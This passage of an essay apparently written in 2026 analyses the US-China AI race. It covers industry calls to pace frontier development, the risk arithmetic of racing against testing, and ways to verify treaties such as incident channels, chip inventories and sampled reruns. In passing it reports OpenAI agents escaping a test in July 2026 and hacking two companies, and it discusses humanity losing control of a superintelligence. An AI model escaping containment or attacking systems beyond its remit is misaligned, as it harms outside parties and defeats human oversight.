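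Fear of China affects what American officials and executives say about regulation, but nobody has yet documented a case in which a laboratory cut a safety test because of a foreign state.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,324 signatures within days, according to Willison (2026), including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the tools were for use if slowing ever became necessary. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and said that competitive pressure was too intense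 for any laboratory to do so alone.

In September Amodei went further and called for slower progress, because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and the OpenAI agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He thought that an extra year or two of work on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk, but that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. Altman agreed within hours, and on 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

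The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside the laboratories. VandeHei and Allen report that it would also let the government block training or releases, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The wait applies to internal use, which a company can otherwise rush without outsiders noticing, but the embedded evaluators would be in a position to notice. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

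Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's largest firms shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a big laboratory with a single family of models can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. He had already said in September that product liability, not an approval system, should discipline AI companies. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies to slow down by themselves and stop asking for anything in return.

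His charge is stronger against the audits than against the waiting period. Audits could well burden small firms if a law covered them, though Congress could exempt models below the frontier. The waiting period is less plausible as a way to capture a market, because Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a competitor that merely caught up would not have to wait. A law with the same wording would mostly burden the leader. The advice to slow down voluntarily does not answer the complaint in the letter that a company which does so alone falls behind.

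Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei proposed a plan for pacing the race while his own company was winning it, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Gould and Bostock's figures give this criticism some support, since even a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about a third of the one year Amodei gave as his lower figure.

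By early December Congress had passed no new law on pacing. VandeHei and Allen report that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic consider their companies' strongest internal models unsafe to release. If those staff are right, controls on public release would not cover the most dangerous systems.

### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers. The country could lose the race. War could break out, because each side would automate more of its military decisions and fear that the balance of power was about to shift. Or humanity could lose control of the winning system, in which case it would not matter much who had built it.

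The first two are familiar from older arms races. The third arises because building AGI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely, so a race rewards whoever takes fewer precautions, including testing. The race also diverts money and researchers from safety work, and its secrecy makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks and colleagues that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

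Measures against one danger can increase another. A faster programme makes the United States less likely to lose the race, but it leaves less time for testing and may frighten China's leaders. Greater secrecy protects the lead but makes it harder for outsiders to spot mistakes. People who argue for racing by considering only the danger of losing therefore overlook most of its drawbacks.

### The case for speed

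Someone who accepts all three dangers can still favour speed, because if others will build the system anyway, a careful laboratory that stops to test may let a careless one finish first. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

An example with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose the leader's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if the leader waits to test it and a 10% chance if it rushes, while the rival's system has a 30% chance. The rival has a 10% chance of finishing first if the leader rushes and a 40% chance if the leader waits. The total risk is then 12% if the leader rushes (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%) and 15% if it waits (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30%). Rushing is safer for everyone, even though it doubles the risk from the leader's own system.

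Waiting becomes safer if the rival's system is less than 20% likely to cause a catastrophe. The case for waiting is also stronger if the delay does little to help the rival finish first. If it raises the rival's chance of doing so only from 10% to 15%, waiting is safer unless the rival's system is more than 95% likely to cause a catastrophe. The case for speed is therefore strongest when the lead is very small, as it might be after a theft, and weak for a laboratory that is eight months ahead and considering a two-week wait.

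Much of the fear of China is about power rather than accidents. A Chinese system that worked perfectly could still give the Communist Party power that Americans would hate it to have. That is a reason to want to win, but it does not show that Chinese engineers would be more careless. People who argue for speed often treat the two concerns as one.

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use some of that time to work on safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not start a preventive war first and that Washington would use the lead for safety, which they say the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing. The second doubt seems more serious, because a government that has argued for years against even a month's delay will find it difficult to accept a longer one.

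If the leader rushes, it can also make the rival more dangerous. The example keeps the rival's risk at 30% whatever the leader does, but a rival that sees the leader rushing may cut its own tests. *America First* suggests that if Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, slower American releases would slow them too. The leader would then lose less by waiting.

A leader that expects a rival to overtake it can still make the rival's system safer by sharing what it knows about controlling AI. No country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But methods for making an AI obey may also make it more useful, so a laboratory might hesitate to share them.

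Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, questions how much finishing first matters. The benefits of advanced AI would arrive over years, and accidents would reduce them. A country that adopted AI later but handled accidents better could end up ahead of the country that adopted it first. This is a good reply for the futures Jackson considers, in which AI causes frequent but survivable damage. It does not answer Harris, who describes a winner that could stop anyone else from competing further.

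## Agreements between rivals and how they could be checked

A government has less reason to rush, steal or attack if it can see a rival's launch coming and knows it could recover from one. To give both sides that confidence, an agreement would have to make a sudden launch visible, limit what the leader could gain by surprise, and reassure the follower that it could safely wait.

All three aims come down to timing. Let *d* be the time a country needs to detect that the other has broken the agreement, *r* the time it then needs to respond, perhaps by restarting its own programme, and *b* the time a cheat needs to gain something that nobody can undo. Cheating is pointless if

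*d* + *r* < *b*

If inspectors would take two months to notice a forbidden project, and the other country would need four more to catch up, cheating is worthwhile only if six months of work would be enough to win for good. Inspections shorten the time to detection, limits on compute lengthen the time a cheater needs to win, and the other country can catch up sooner if it keeps its chips and researchers. If a laboratory could get from AGI to superintelligence in three weeks, no inspector would be quick enough, and the agreement would have to stop such projects from starting.

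### Incident channels and advance notice

An incident channel is a direct line that one government can use to warn another that an AI system has done, or may be about to do, something dangerous. Its main use is to stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July 2026 hacked at least two other companies. If one of those had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might reasonably have suspected the US government.

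If an American lab's AI agents accidentally attacked a rival state's computers, a call from Washington would calm the rival's leaders only if they believed it. They might not, because a state that had attacked deliberately would also want to call it an accident. Washington could support its account with records of what the agents did and technical details that helped the rival shut them out. The two governments would need to agree in advance on what to hand over, because negotiating over a lab's confidential logs would be difficult during a crisis.

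Advance notice of large training runs would do more to reveal a launch, and it has a Cold War precedent. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Each could check the other's notices with its own warning satellites. A satellite can detect the heat from a data centre, but the heat doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

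To check a notice, inspectors would have to confirm the size of the announced training run and establish that there were no unannounced ones, which is harder. Notices would also have to cover internal use. Otherwise a laboratory could truthfully announce a run but not disclose that it was using the finished model to develop the next one. Giving notice also creates a risk, because a rival that knows when a run will end knows when the weights will be worth stealing.

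### Counting chips and checking their work

A limit on training or using a model has to start with an inventory of chips, because nobody can copy chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous on-site monitoring of chip use at declared clusters. Measuring power, heat and network traffic at a cluster's perimeter would give only clues to how the chips were being used, so the treaty would probably also need tamper-proof cameras, inspectors in the building and mechanisms in the chips themselves. Some of these mechanisms would let the treaty's executive council switch chips off remotely if it could not confirm compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses round-the-clock surveillance at nuclear sites, but governments would find a remote off switch much harder to accept,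 because foreigners could use it to halt useful services along with forbidden research.

Inspectors must also look for undeclared clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite and infrared images, news and social media posts about construction, and the records of firms that supply specialised parts for data centres. It also suggests visiting sites during construction to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Inspectors would have good reason to be suspicious of an implausible declaration, such as a major AI company's claim to have spent $1 billion of compute on simulating the weather.

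Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rejects simply shutting them down, because that would also stop valuable work that the agreement allows. One alternative is to rerun a random sample of the declared work and compare the results. If a fraction *f* of the declared work is false and inspectors rerun *n* pieces of it, the chance that they catch at least one false piece is

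1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the reported computing work is false, rerunning 300 randomly chosen pieces of it gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false piece. If 10% is false, 30 pieces are enough. Sampling can therefore take fairly little computing, but it can't detect work done on chips that the inspectors haven't found.

Inspectors can also classify work from simple measurements, such as the traffic between chips. Ordinary training makes thousands of chips exchange updates constantly, while answering customers does not. However, a model undergoing reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers, so its measurements look a lot like those from answering customers. The same is true of a model designing its successor, which is the activity a rival would most want to know about.

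### Why small runs weaken the checks

Any check based on compute works only if dangerous training needs many chips. An H100 running at 40% of its top eight-bit speed performs about 2.5 × 10²² operations a year, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year. As algorithms improve, fewer chips can train an equally capable model. The table uses the range of rates given earlier for gains in algorithmic efficiency.

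| Time after the limit is set | Efficiency doubles each year | Sixfold each year | Fiftyfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 4,000 chips | 4,000 chips | 4,000 chips |
| One year | 2,000 | 670 | 80 |
| Two years | 1,000 | 110 | 2 |

After two years at the sixfold rate, the cluster would draw about as much electricity as a large supermarket, and no satellite would detect it. To keep the same models out of reach, the treaty's limit would have to fall from 10²⁶ operations to about 3 × 10²⁴. Each cut would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection.

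Developers are also getting better at training one model across many small clusters, a problem that both studies of verification raise. Inspectors who exempted every site with fewer than 1,000 chips could miss a large project spread over a hundred such sites.

These problems are serious, but they build up over years. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a limit on compute would also slow the algorithmic gains that undermine the limit. A small hidden training run in 2028 would mostly reproduce what a large declared run could have done in 2026. A cheater would have to go well beyond that to get decisively ahead, which would take more chips or more time, and either would make detection more likely.

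### Inspectors and spies

Access that reassures a rival can also help it steal. An inspector who walks through a data centre may learn how the laboratory connects its chips, and many of the most valuable methods are short enough to remember. The same visit would show a saboteur which cooling units to hit. China also has another reason to refuse inspections, since an honest count of its chips would reveal how few good ones it has.

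The best protection is to limit the information that leaves the laboratory. Three hundred reruns that each produce only "match" or "no match" give the inspectors 300 bits of information, while the weights of a one-terabyte model contain eight trillion. The reruns need the weights and the training data, so they would have to take place inside the laboratory, on a machine that both countries had examined and that never left. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty. From 1996, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on "information barriers", devices to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the secret measurements. Governments never put them into regular use. A barrier for AI would have to protect a far more complicated secret, and a laboratory trying to reach SL5 would see the machine as another way for attackers to get in.

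Both sides would have reason to mistrust inspectors. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal a Chinese AGI, but it also recommends putting AGI on the diplomatic agenda with China and developing a sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI. Chinese officials would want to know whether American inspectors had come to check compliance with an agreement or to prepare a theft.

### Sharing the benefits

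A follower has more reason to wait if it expects to gain from the leader's success. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, includes technology-sharing agreements among the inducements that could make the status quo more attractive than an attack. For example, the leader might guarantee the follower access to its models or sell it chips.

The follower would have to check that it was getting what the leader had promised. It could test the model it received but not a better one the leader had kept back, so even this arrangement needs some inspection of how the leader uses AI internally. A promise to share superintelligence later also faces the commitment problem, because nobody could enforce it by then. Chips on the follower's soil would be more reassuring than a promise, but they would also help it race.

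American policy is moving the other way. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the meeting that keeping American labs ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

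### Mazarr's restraint and resilience

Resilient Equilibrium, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr's alternative to deterrence by sabotage, would require much less inspection. The two countries would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would work together against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that others did not expect it to subjugate them.

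Mazarr's plan combines this reassurance with better intelligence on foreign AI programmes and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Its main element is resilience across society, including stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and practice at running services when systems fail. Its greatest strength is that much of it would be worth doing even if China broke every promise.

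Mazarr accepts that promises alone can't overcome the distrust between the two countries, and treats the promises as a base for further measures. Covert sabotage is the most tempting way to break the promise not to attack, and the hardest to detect, because it can be mistaken for bad luck.

Mazarr's call for transparency also conflicts with the plan's proposal that the United States hide and disperse parts of its AI industry, because nobody can count chips at a secret site. A country could instead declare its sites and then harden them, which would keep much of the resilience. Whether such light checks are enough depends on *b*. If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, *b* is long and a government can tolerate finding out late, but if a few months could be decisive, the plan would leave the follower almost as frightened as before.

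### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Official US-China talks on AI safety had been halted for two years, according to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). In May 2026 Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials then met in New York before the September summit and discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warnings. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

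During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments committed in writing to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The White House also said that the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But the Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it AI throughout. If the governments give different accounts of what they agreed to call the technology, they may well disagree about what counts as an incident, which neither text defines. In mid-November, neither government had yet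 said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The November meeting in Shenzhen produced mostly spoken statements. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, but it records no agreement on military AI. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's call may find support at home because, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's AI companies are finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

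Bessent made the most specific claim in a television interview on 20 November, when he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Moments later he described a narrower rule, under which no "major military operation" could start without a human. That rule would allow a drone to choose its own target in a small operation. Neither government has explained how the rule would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

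| Commitment | Where it appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' written statements, September | Any limit on AI development |
| Incident channel | Both governments' written statements, September | Which incidents count, who answers, what follows |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | China's written list, September | The memorandum itself, which the militaries were to conclude "as soon as possible" |
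| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent's prepared speech, 10 November | A Chinese text, a date |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | A text, a definition, a check |
| Action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability" | China's official account, November | The plan itself, and whether it will cover AI |

In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent presented the Shenzhen meeting as a way to advance the dialogue. It is unclear whether the separate November session promised in the written statements took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

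None of these commitments would yet make a launch visible or limit what a leader could gain from one. They may still be useful. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the contacts between officials and militaries as an effort to make stability depend less on the two countries' leaders, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

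Russia is not part of the September commitments or the Shenzhen claims. Its absence matters little for limits on training, because Russia is far from the frontier. It matters more for promises about sabotage and about keeping humans in command, since Russia has skilled hackers and a large nuclear arsenal. A Chinese or American laboratory might also try to hide a project on Russian soil, so a serious treaty would eventually need inspectors there.

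### Cheating and enforcement

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Perry World House collection, place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspecting one means inspecting the other and exposing many economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies instead of a universal treaty. Its members would make military systems recognisable through watermarks, distinct hardware or special safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from rich markets. Marking military systems could prevent some false alarms, but it would not help much in Harris's scenario, where the frightening system is a private company's general-purpose model and labelling it "civilian" would not reassure anyone.

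Sceptics have a strong example in the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme. A country might cheat on an AI treaty by using smuggled chips. If the earlier estimate is right, about 75,000 advanced chips reached China through Malaysia without a licence and would already be unaccounted for when a treaty began. Together, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under three weeks.

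Detecting a violation is also useless without a response. No court could make the United States or China obey, so the usual punishment would be for the other country to start racing again. That threat deters a country that would gain only a few weeks by cheating, but not one that expects to be too far ahead to catch by the time anyone notices. Sanctions might hurt, but both countries have already withstood many of them.

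Defenders of talks often respond by proposing more modest goals. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has an interest in talking about safety even if it does not trust China, share its models or slow down. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, likewise think that neither country is ready to slow down but that they have plenty to discuss. These arguments hold for incident channels, which work only if both governments want to avoid an accidental war. But they do not show that limits on training would work, because those limits need much stronger checks.

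Thorbecke argues in a September column that the talks should help each side understand the other's fears well enough that suspicion doesn't become an excuse for reckless acceleration. She wants the talks kept separate from economic competition. That will be difficult while Bessent handles both AI and trade, and an account linked to China's state broadcaster has already warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China.

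The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated, had no inspectors, and a germ laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building. The treaties that limited long-range missiles fared better because the missiles were large and each side could count them. Frontier AI training in 2026 is also still hard to hide, because it needs enormous buildings and chips from a handful of suppliers. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, training will become easier to hide, so governments that want a treaty they can check would do better to negotiate while the buildings are still easy to find.
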